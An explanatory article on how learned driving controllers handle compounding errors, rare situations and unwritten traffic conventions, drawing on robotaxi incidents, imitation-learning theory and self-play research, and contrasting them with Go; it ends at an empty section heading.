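# How learned controllers cope with errors and unwritten rules in public settings

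## What streets demand that board games do not

A learned controller is a program, at least partly trained rather than hand-written, that turns sensor readings into a machine's movements. Learned controllers steer driverless taxis, delivery robots on pavements and a few robots in homes. Each contains a policy, which maps what the controller observes to what it does. Many of the methods for training policies come from research on games, and in chess and Go the resulting programs have played better than any human for years. Progress in public places has been slower. Google started its driverless-car project in 2009, and seventeen years later Waymo, the company that grew out of it, still serves a limited set of cities, under conditions that regulators can tighten at short notice.

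Streets are harder than board games for learned controllers, partly because cameras get dirty and tyres slip. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from sharing the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who rely on unwritten rules and can be injured or killed by a mistake. Driverless cars have the longest public record of how trained software copes with these conditions.

### One left turn

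Where traffic drives on the right, a car turning left at a green light without an arrow must wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. A driverless car's software handles this by repeating a cycle of four steps several times a second.

Sensing comes first. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that lists nearby objects with their type, position and speed, such as a car 60 metres away approaching at 12 metres per second. Prediction then gives each object one or more likely paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. The oncoming car will probably go straight on, but it may turn. Planning compares the driverless car's options, such as waiting, creeping forward or going, and selects a path that makes progress without passing too close to any predicted path. Action converts the selected path into steering, throttle and brake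 commands.

Driving on streets leaves little margin for error. If an oncoming car is 60 metres from a junction and travelling at 12 metres per second, it arrives in five seconds, so a turn that takes four leaves one second to spare. If the car is really travelling at 15 metres per second, it arrives in four seconds and leaves no time to spare. The other driver may also brake when she sees the turning car edge out, or speed up to close the gap, so the correct prediction of her behaviour depends partly on the controller's own plan.

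In current systems, sensing and prediction are mostly learned: engineers train neural networks on labelled images and on recordings of how road users moved. Action is mostly hand-written, using control equations that long predate machine learning. Planning varies most between companies. Some planners search through candidate paths and score them with formulas that engineers wrote. Others use a trained network to propose a path and hand-written checks that can reject it. Tesla describes a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Companies publish few details, so outsiders can rarely tell exactly which parts of a given fleet's software are learned. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer who helped found the California PATH research programme at Berkeley, argues in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that driving software cannot depend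 on machine learning alone and needs explicit algorithmic guardrails.

In June 2022, a wrong prediction led to a crash involving a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Mary Cummings, an automation researcher and former adviser to the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes the case in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, drawing on a report by the safety expert Michael Woon. The robotaxi began a left turn between two cars, and the path its software chose was feasible. Halfway through, the software predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius in the right lane would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction. The Prius went straight on and hit it, and the collision injured passengers in both cars. Stopping is the cautious choice in most situations, but here it left the robotaxi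 in the Prius's path.

### Go and the city street compared

Go is a closed domain, meaning a task with complete written rules, an agreed score and an exact simulator. City driving is an open domain, meaning a setting where nobody can list all the possible situations in advance.

The rules of Go, which is played with stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, are complete. The Tromp–Taylor version, popular with programmers, fits into about ten sentences and settles which moves are legal in any position. A vehicle code runs to hundreds of pages and still leaves a great deal open. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on how drivers deal with one another, gives the example of a lane change in dense traffic, where the law forbids a collision but doesn't describe how a driver should get others to open a gap. Streets also present situations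 that no one thought to write rules for. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions flooded streets, a power cut and the traffic around a fireworks display among the recent troubles of Waymo's cars.

Go also has a clear score. The player with more points wins, and a half-point in the second player's compensation rules out ties. Driving has several goals (safety, speed, comfort, legality, consideration for others) and no agreed way to weigh them against each other, so engineers have to choose the weights and may choose badly. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars because some had driven into closed freeway lanes. The possible causes given in the filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), were a failure to recognise the construction zone and "inappropriately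 prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second is a fault in the weights, in which the software may have registered the closure but ranked it too low.

A Go simulator is exact because the rules fully define the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned from about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and every move had the same consequence as it would on a physical board. A driving simulator has to imitate tyres, rain, glare and people who respond to the car. Wang and colleagues describe traffic as a continuous feedback loop in which road users affect and react to one another. If the simulated pedestrians never hesitate at the kerb, the controller gets no practice with pedestrians who do.

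A Go program's mistakes harm no one. When it loses, it can learn from the loss and start another game. AlphaGo Zero began its training by playing at random. A car cannot safely learn left turns on a public street by trial and error, so developers use recordings, simulation and test drives with a person at the wheel.

The last difference is that one side's gain in Go is the other's loss, while drivers share an interest in avoiding crashes. Because Go is finite and has no ties, one player must have a strategy that wins against anything the other does, although nobody has found it. Two drivers who meet at a junction disagree at most over who goes first. They collide if both go and lose time if both wait, but either order works as long as both expect the same one. The best policy therefore depends on what other drivers do. Keeping to the right is correct in San Francisco and dangerous in London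 only because of how everyone else drives. Baffling an opponent can win a game of Go, but baffling other drivers at a junction makes it more dangerous because they can't tell who will go first.

### Law, convention and courtesy

Wang and colleagues divide the norms of the road into legal and social ones. Social norms include both conventions and courtesies. A convention is a shared expectation about behaviour that works because others follow it, whether or not it is law. A courtesy is giving up something one is entitled to keep, as when a driver on a main road slows to let another car merge. People plan around conventions, so breaking one catches them off guard, whereas withholding a courtesy usually causes irritation at worst.

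All of these apply at a four-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign. California law requires a driver to yield to a car that is already in the junction and, if two arrive together from different roads, to the one on the right. When four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule doesn't settle who goes first. Drivers work it out with a glance or by rolling forward a little, which by convention claims the turn. A driver may also let a later arrival go first as a courtesy.

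When a driver waves someone through, the gesture works only if both people read it the same way. The driver who accepts is still legally responsible for looking out for others, such as a cyclist the first driver did not see. A driverless car's software has to detect a hand behind a windscreen and work out whom the gesture is for. Gestures can also carry legal force, as when a police officer directs traffic by hand. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall to improve how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control, according to a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Wang and colleagues note that drivers often prefer to communicate implicitly, by how they accelerate or slow down, which gives a controller no discrete signal to detect.

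California law forbids double parking, with narrow exceptions, but on many city streets people expect delivery vans to do it and expect the traffic behind to steer round them, crossing the centre line if necessary. A car that waits for the van to leave may block the street for ten minutes, but pulling out requires a judgement about whether the van is about to move. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, a slight violation that keeps traffic moving, in which a driver stuck behind a car waiting to turn left crosses a solid white line to pass it on the right.

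Since 2023, police in California may stop pedestrians for crossing outside a crosswalk only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. Pedestrians must still yield to cars that are close, and drivers must still take care. In practice, who gives way depends on the street. Drivers tend to brake for anyone who steps off the kerb on a slow shopping street, but usually not on a six-lane road, where most pedestrians wait.

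An automated car can confuse other drivers by obeying traffic rules strictly. Wang and colleagues imagine one that waits exactly three seconds at every stop sign while other drivers wonder why it does not move. US traffic codes generally require a complete stop without specifying how long, so this is a weaker example of law conflicting with custom than they suggest, but it still shows that lawful behaviour can be hard for others to interpret. Wang and colleagues say they do not want automated vehicles to break traffic rules, only to understand the norms that human drivers follow.

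### How much error each setting tolerates

Error tolerance is how often, and how badly, a system may fail before people in a given setting stop accepting it. Go programs have a high error tolerance. A program that loses 1% of its games against the best professionals is still rated roughly 800 Elo points above them, and players kept using superhuman Go programs even after researchers found ways to beat them reliably.

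For driving, the obvious yardstick is what people achieve. Shladover, using NHTSA's traffic statistics, puts fatal crashes in the United States at about one per 3.6 million hours of driving and injury crashes at about one per 61,000 hours. Somebody who drove day and night at those rates would go 411 years between fatal crashes and seven years between crashes with an injury. Suppose now that a controller makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. To match the human average it may have one fatal crash in

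3,600,000 × 36,000 ≈ 130 billion decisions,

and one injury crash in about 2.2 billion. A game of Go lasts perhaps 240 moves, half of them the program's own, so one loss in a hundred games is one loss in about 12,000 decisions. The two rates differ by a factor of roughly ten million.

The comparison is crude. Ten decisions a second is a convenient figure, successive decisions are nearly identical, and most errors do no harm because the next cycle corrects them. The human average also mixes drunk drivers with sober ones and freeways with side streets. A controller therefore has to keep harmful runs of errors to about one in 130 billion decisions, but it can make harmless errors in between. A few thousand hours of faultless driving provide almost no evidence of whether it can meet that standard.

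On public streets, a regulator may also withdraw permission before anyone is hurt. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in the city. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November, saying they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working.

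### Driverless operation and its present scale

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person supervises constantly. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task. At Level 4, which is what people usually mean by "driverless", the ADS also deals with its own failures, so nobody in the car has to be ready to step in, but it operates only within set limits. Level 5 would remove those limits, and no company offers it.

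The limits make up the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which the developer intends the ADS to work. Setting them is the main way to make an open domain smaller. A company can exclude snow or freeways, but it cannot exclude pedestrians who behave unexpectedly. Regulators can also shrink the domain, as the California order did. Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. After the order, it suspended freeway trips in all five but continued its service on ordinary streets.

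That service is the largest in the United States. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counts 15 cities, which differs from the count of 13 areas. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and over half a million by November. Data from California's utilities regulator make the later claim plausible. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state in September, or about 357,000 a week. By the end of June the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had, by Waymo's own comparison. Mileage overstates how much service the company provides, since its cars carried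 no passenger for nearly half of their California miles in the third quarter.

Figures for other companies are harder to compare. Baidu (2026) says its Apollo Go service covers 30 cities worldwide, but the count includes places such as London where it is only testing. The fleet drove 34 million "autonomous kilometres" in the third quarter, fewer than the roughly 54 million Waymo drove in California alone, and Baidu does not report how many of its kilometres had nobody at the wheel. In Texas, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered with the state for driverless operation in mid-November and Waymo had 1,321, though Teslarati points out in *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) that registration does not mean a car is carrying riders.

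Some of the newest vehicles have no manual controls. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which takes passengers in Austin and Dallas, has no steering wheel or pedals. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox won US approval in July to charge for rides in a car without a steering wheel, with a limit of 2,500 cars a year, as Popa reported in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026). A passenger who sees such a car begin a bad turn cannot take over the steering.

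## How small errors grow and why rare situations matter most

Developers usually begin training a driving policy with imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded human behaviour. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, people drive cars fitted with sensors while a computer logs the sensor readings, steering and speed, often ten times a second. Engineers cut the logs into examples, each pairing the sensor readings with what the driver did next. A training program feeds the examples to a neural network, compares its output with the driver's action and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. After many rounds, the engineers measure the remaining error on recordings kept out of training.

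A network that labels photographs learns in the same way, but its labels don't affect which photographs it receives next, whereas a steering command changes what the cameras record afterwards. Suppose the recorded drivers nearly always stayed within 20 centimetres of the middle of their lane, and the policy steers slightly too far to the right. Two seconds later the car is 40 centimetres off centre, where the training data contain few examples. The network's next output is likely to be worse, and the car may drift further. Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from those in its training data. Careful drivers rarely end up on the verge, so they rarely demonstrate how to get back from it.

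### From 0.06 mistakes to 36

Suppose a task takes T steps, and a policy trained to imitate a human expert has an error rate of ε per step in the situations the expert encounters. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that when mistakes do affect later steps, the average number can grow with T²ε.

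The reasoning is short. Until the policy makes its first mistake, it meets the same situations as the expert, so ε describes it correctly. After that mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε says nothing about its behaviour there. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the task is at most Tε, and the mistake can spoil at most T steps, so

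extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

A policy that decides ten times a second for one minute makes T = 600 decisions. If its error rate is one in ten thousand (ε = 0.0001), then Tε is 0.06 and T²ε is 36. At least 94 in 100 one-minute drives contain no mistake. In the worst case, the other six go wrong at the first step and stay wrong to the end, for an average of 36 bad steps per drive across all 100. If mistakes are equally likely at each step, a drive that goes wrong has about half its steps left, so the average is about 18, still 300 times the naive figure of 0.06. Doubling the drive to two minutes doubles Tε to 0.12 and quadruples T²ε to 144.

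*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) counts an action as an error whenever it differs from the expert's. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so a collision is scored on the same scale as poor lane-keeping. The bound covers only the cost beyond the expert's own, so it leaves out crashes that the expert would also have had. It is tight, because this extra cost does grow quadratically on some problems, but it describes the worst case, and the cost grows more slowly on many tasks.

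Growth is milder when mistakes are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues suppose that the expert takes over right after a wrong action, and define u as the most that action can then add to the total cost. The policy's extra cost is at most uTε. If a driver can always correct a small drift for a cost of five steps, the extra cost in the one-minute example is at most 0.3 instead of 36. On an empty road u is probably small. For a car that has just turned across oncoming traffic, u may be as large as the cost of all the remaining steps, and the theorem then offers no improvement. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, which recordings of a human driver don't measure.

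*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that imitation from recordings alone can keep error growth linear in the length of the task when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The method penalises the policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. The proof assumes that the policy uses the same network weights at every step and that some setting of those weights reproduces the expert exactly. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall, adjusted for the length of the task, did not grow as the task got longer.

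A learned policy can match a move in Go exactly but a steering angle only approximately. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that if the policy is smooth and always gives the same output for the same input, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system where disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses specially constructed systems, so it does not show how often this happens on real roads. In the paper's simulations, committing to a short sequence of actions at a time, called action chunking, reduced the growth. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can prevent it.

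### Teaching a policy to recover

The oldest remedy also spreads out the training data. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's PilotNet, a network that turned camera images into steering commands, trained on artificially shifted and rotated views as well as real ones. An image shifted to the right looks like the view from a car that has drifted, and engineers can pair it with a command that steers back to the middle. The method takes little effort, but it covers only the deviations that engineers think to add. They can easily fake a sideways shift in a camera image, but not the aftermath of a wrong guess about another driver.

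DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples from the policy's own driving. Ross and colleagues introduced it as a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add those answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

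Over the rounds, the data increasingly include situations that the policy's own mistakes produce. With enough rounds, the extra cost is again at most about uTε, but the relevant ε can now be measured on the training data. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a computer program acted as the expert. For cars, step 3 is the laborious part. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies manual labelling as the obstacle to using DAgger at scale, and somebody also has to sit behind the wheel while a half-trained policy drives off course.

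Closed-loop fine-tuning with reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy drives in a simulator, a formula rewards progress and penalises collisions, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Because the policy encounters the consequences of its own mistakes, it gets practice at recovering from them. However, someone must write the reward by hand, which involves the difficult task of weighing safety against speed, and training requires an enormous number of simulated drives. If the policy works from camera images, the simulator must also render every frame.

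A compromise that takes fewer resources is to let the policy drive in simulation but use the original human recording as the target. Whenever the car wanders, the training program steers it back to the recorded path. This works near that path but less well further away, where the human's recorded actions become a poor guide to what the car should do.

### The remedies side by side

In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on two published driving models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, which both plan a path from camera images. Their own method, OPTED, is a form of DAgger in which a program replaces the expert. They first trained this program, the "teacher", by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator that gave it the exact positions of lanes and vehicles instead of images. The camera-based model then drove through reconstructions of real streets, and the teacher supplied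 the right path from each position the model reached.

The team fine-tuned on 1,669 scenes of 20 seconds and tested on 441 others. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays outside a four-metre corridor around the human driver's path. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car gets.

| Model and further training | Distance from recorded path (m) | Closed-loop score (%) | Kilometres per infraction |
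|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 as released | 4.34 | 26.5 | 0.23 |
| with more behaviour cloning | 0.60 | 12.8 | 0.24 |
| with driving steered back to the recording | 0.75 | 32.9 | 0.42 |
| with the teacher's corrections | 1.67 | 41.8 | 0.43 |
| VaVAM as released | 6.78 | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| with more behaviour cloning | 4.43 | 25.2 | 0.18 |
| with driving steered back to the recording | 4.92 | 30.7 | 0.22 |
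| with the teacher's corrections | 6.20 | 37.1 | 0.25 |

More behaviour cloning made LTFv6's predictions far more accurate but halved its driving score. Training on the teacher's corrections left its predictions nearly three times less accurate than behaviour cloning did, but more than tripled the score. Extra cloning did help VaVAM, which Da Col and colleagues attribute to the model adapting to the simulator's images and scenes. Training on their own mistakes improved both models further.

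None of these models drives well. The best version of LTFv6 had an infraction, meaning a collision it caused or a departure from the road, every 430 metres. The share of scenes in which it caused a collision rose from 10.2% to 23.4% after retraining. Da Col and colleagues point out that the retrained model gets further before it fails, and that the distance between collisions is about the same as before. The other cars in the test replay recorded movements, so they cannot brake to avoid a crash.

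A separate test without images compared reinforcement learning with the teacher's corrections, starting both from the same imitation policy, which scored 68.2%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 93.9% after 22 million simulated drives, and corrections raised it to 93.0% after 160,000. To get within 5% of the teacher's score, the policy needed 6.2 million drives with reinforcement learning and 6,800 with corrections. The count for corrections excludes the 22 million drives used to train the teacher. OPTED moves this long trial and error into a simulator that takes little compute, and one teacher can then train several models. Reinforcement learning still achieved a longer distance per infraction, at 3.47 kilometres against 2.86.

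### Accurate predictions and bad driving

Distance from a recorded path is an open-loop score. At every instant, the model makes a prediction from the human driver's recorded position, and that prediction has no effect on where the test places it next, so a model that drifts 10 centimetres to the right each second never accumulates the drift. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it meets next, so the drift adds up until the car hits the kerb.

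An average distance also counts a deviation of half a metre towards a cyclist the same as one towards an empty lane. Since most recordings show someone driving straight ahead, a model can do well by assuming that the car will carry on as before. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models did well on standard benchmarks using only the motion of their own car.

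Some failures occur after planning, when other software turns the planned path into steering and braking. VaVAM does not receive the car's own speed, and fewer than 1% of the scenes in its two main planning datasets exceed 50 km/h, compared with 22% of test scenes. On fast roads, it planned paths that were too slow for the car's speed. The control software tried to follow them, and the car swerved off the road. When Da Col and colleagues limited the combined force of braking and cornering, VaVAM's score after correction rose from 37.1% to 50.6% without further training.

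Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) reached a more favourable view of open-loop scores in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained a series of models that differed in size and amount of training but shared one design, and found that failures in closed-loop simulation fell as prediction error fell. They argue that earlier studies found no such agreement because they compared models with different architectures and training objectives. Both findings can be true, since prediction error may rank larger and smaller versions of one model correctly and still mislead when the training method changes, as it did for LTFv6. The agreement at Waymo also follows partly from how failure is defined. A simulated drive fails if the car causes a collision, but also if it gets much further or much less far than the human driver did, so success partly means imitating the human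 closely.

### The curse of rarity

The long tail is the many situations that each occur very rarely, such as a Highway Patrol car holding back freeway traffic. A policy has few examples of these situations to copy, and an error in one is more likely to hurt someone. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how this rarity affects training. A learning algorithm uses samples of driving to estimate which way to adjust the network. If safety depends only on critical moments, the other samples carry no information about how to improve safety, and the estimate becomes extremely noisy.

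The effect grows as critical moments become rarer. If a fraction ρ of the samples is critical, the variance of an estimate from ordinary driving is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate from critical samples alone. If one example in 100,000 is critical, the training program needs about 100,000 times as many samples for the same precision. With 512 examples per adjustment, a typical batch size, a critical example appears about once in 195 adjustments. Liu and Feng count near misses as critical along with crashes, which makes critical samples less rare. But even a recording that ends in a crash may consist mostly of uneventful driving. Dangerous events are also rare in testing, so some simulators produce them deliberately.

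Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. At the US average of one injury crash per 61,000 hours, that much driving would include about seven injury crashes and have about a 12% chance of including a fatal one. Professional drivers in test cars probably crash less often than average. A policy trained on these recordings therefore learns from a huge number of ordinary junctions but, at best, a handful of the events that matter most.

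Jeon and colleagues looked for the effect inside trained policies, using simple classifiers called linear probes to test whether the networks' internal signals contained the future positions of nearby vehicles. Policies trained on more data were better at ignoring irrelevant distant cars, but in near-collisions their signals still reflected the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers altered the signals to match what that vehicle really did, the planned path usually became safer, which suggests that the policies could plan around a danger but did not represent it in time. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed other cars at random, although an emptier road should be easier, apparently because they had come to depend on surrounding traffic for reasons mostly unrelated to avoiding it.

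### What more data buys

The Waymo experiment is the largest published test of whether scale helps. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million adjustable weights, and found that closed-loop failures fell as a power law with the computing used in training. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures. The curve for prediction error, however, bent at the top end and fitted much better with a constant added, which represents error that further training would not remove. Part of that error may come from unpredictability in how people behave. Baniodeh and colleagues also list less fundamental causes, including repeated passes over the same data, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller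 than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. They suspect that driving models need so many examples because the less common kinds of driving appear so rarely in the data.

In smaller studies, gains level off sooner. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, behaviour cloning stopped improving much after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that progress slowed after about 8,000 scenes for planners that output a single path. Diffusion planners, which turn random noise into one of several plausible paths, kept improving up to the study's largest dataset. Single-path planners may do worse because they average different options, and the average of passing a parked van on the left and waiting behind it is a path into the van. The plateau seems to depend on the type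 of model as well as on the data.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an imitation model called SMART caused collisions after training on different amounts of data. The model caused a collision in 6.9% of nine-second test scenes with three hours of recordings, 3.3% with thirty hours, and 1.6% with 52 days. The first halving took ten times as much data, and the second took about forty times as much. If another halving also took forty times as much, it would need roughly six years of recordings. A rate of 1.6% is about one collision for every nine minutes of simulated driving. This is far above the human average, though it does not estimate the rate on real streets because the other cars in the test could not react. In the same test, a policy that practised mainly against copies of itself, with half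 an hour of human data, caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes.

Choosing data carefully may help more than collecting it in bulk. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided a dataset into kinds of driving, estimated how quickly each kind improved a score for safe and lawful driving, and repeatedly added whichever helped most. Their method outperformed other selection methods with up to 80% less data. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that creates rare scenes by converting ordinary videos into synthetic multi-camera footage, which made policies more robust to rare events in closed-loop simulation. The benefit depended on how well the source videos matched the target events, and extra volume alone was not enough. Engineers must therefore identify a rare situation, such as a freeway construction closure, before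 they can match footage to it.

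## Why practice against copies does not teach local conventions

Self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, is a form of reinforcement learning in which a policy practises against copies of itself. It suits driving in some respects, because it needs no recordings of people and the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder situations. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the simulated traffic runs on the same policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

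Copies of a policy share its habits. A policy trained only against copies of itself can become very good at traffic in which everybody drives as it does, but that traffic may look nothing like the traffic in San Francisco or Singapore. This matters much less in Go, for a reason that goes back to a theorem John von Neumann published in 1928.

### Why a copy is a good enough opponent in Go

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Go is a two-player zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss), and in such games the equilibria are interchangeable. Suppose Ann and Bob have two equilibria, (A, B) and (A′, B′). Write u(A, B) for Ann's average score when she plays A and he plays B. Ann wants this number high and Bob wants it low. Then

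u(A, B) ≥ u(A′, B) ≥ u(A′, B′) ≥ u(A, B′) ≥ u(A, B).

The first step holds because A is Ann's best answer to B, and the second because B′ is Bob's best answer to A′. The third holds because A′ is Ann's best answer to B′, and the fourth because B is Bob's best answer to A. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four combinations give the same score. Ann can therefore learn A in one training run and play against a Bob who learned B′ in another without lowering her score. Bob can't do better with any other strategy, because B is already his best answer to A.

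When self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that no opponent, human or machine, can exploit a fully converged Go policy.

Real Go programs have not fully converged. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program. Its best-known strategy, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo made ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play it without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. This is another case of covariate shift, since KataGo's copies had presumably seldom built such rings against each other, so KataGo had little practice at judging them.

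KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added more positions, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which was making 65,536 search steps per move. The extra training made the attacks less reliable, but the rings still worked, in shapes that human players handle easily.

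KataGo loses these games because its training is imperfect, and the rules of Go contain everything it would need to play better. A driving policy can reach a perfect equilibrium in self-play and still cause a head-on collision on its first day on the road, because driving has several incompatible equilibria and local drivers may follow a different one. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play are in variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum, where players can gain or lose together.

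### Left or right

Two cars meet on a narrow road without markings, and each driver swerves to their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise they collide and each scores −10.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | −10 |
| **Keep right** | −10 | 1 |

"Everyone keeps left" is an equilibrium and so is "everyone keeps right", with equal scores. (In a third, unstable equilibrium both drivers choose at random, and half of all meetings end in a crash.)

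Suppose a policy in training currently keeps right with probability p. Against a copy, keeping right earns p − 10(1 − p) on average and keeping left earns (1 − p) − 10p, so the advantage of keeping right is

11(2p − 1).

If the network's random starting weights put p, the probability of keeping right, at 0.51, keeping right scores 0.22 more on average than keeping left. Training then raises p, which increases the advantage, until the policy always keeps right. If p starts at 0.49, the same process produces a policy that always keeps left. Nothing in the game favours either side, so about half of all training runs should end each way, and two policies from separate runs should clash about half the time. Policies of both kinds score perfectly against their own copies, so those scores don't show which kind is fit for London.

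On a real road, everyone else has already chosen which side to drive on. A policy that learned the wrong side collides whenever it meets another car, and more self-play cannot correct this, because the policy already gets the highest possible score against copies of itself.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a larger version in which ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only the area around it. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. They trained 20 separate groups, and every group came to drive on the left or on the right. When they moved an agent into a group with the opposite custom, it earned less than it had in its original group.

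Many conventions have more than two options. In a second game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send a listener one of 20 symbols. To communicate reliably, they need a different symbol for each landmark, and there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign them. If every assignment is equally likely, two agents from separate runs share a language about once in 6,840 pairings. As Lerer and Peysakhovich expected, speakers and listeners from different runs scored badly together.

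Self-play can also miss a convention that would be better for everyone. In a third game, two agents could each gather plants worth 1 point or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each, but an agent that reached the stag alone got nothing. Early in training, the partner was rarely in the right place, so hunting usually scored nothing and both agents settled for plants. The agents did not learn to hunt in any of the ordinary self-play runs.

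### Learning the custom from a few examples

Lerer and Peysakhovich propose fixing this by showing the policy a little of the local behaviour during training. They kept the reward from the game and added a second term that favours policies giving high probability to actions observed in the group the agent will join. In the traffic game, 20 observations, each recording one situation and what an agent did in it, were enough to get new agents to drive on their group's side of the road. An agent trained only to copy the same 20 observations drove badly. Self-play already taught driving, so the observations only had to steer training towards one of two equilibria.

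Agents in the third game often learned to hunt too when given a moderate number of examples from a hunting partner. The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention and that nobody gains by breaking it. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave cases where interests partly conflict to later research. Two drivers who both want to go first at a junction have such a conflict.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and may give each other only a few restricted hints. Programs that train together can develop private codes that a stranger has no way to know. For example, a hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card". *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposes a method that doesn't require observing the stranger. It shuffles arbitrary labels, such as the colours, between partners during training, so that a code built on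 one particular colour stops working. This helps when partners can coordinate on something that doesn't depend on the labels. On a symmetrical road, however, shuffling left and right during training leaves two strangers no basis for choosing the same side, so the policy has to learn from another source which side people use.

Diplomacy resembles traffic more than Hanabi does because its players compete for territory but need allies. Cornelisse and colleagues recount that self-play programs in Diplomacy also developed consistent conventions that transferred poorly to human partners. Researchers trained better partners by penalising programs for departing from a model of human play. Driving researchers later adopted this penalty.

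### GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion kilometres

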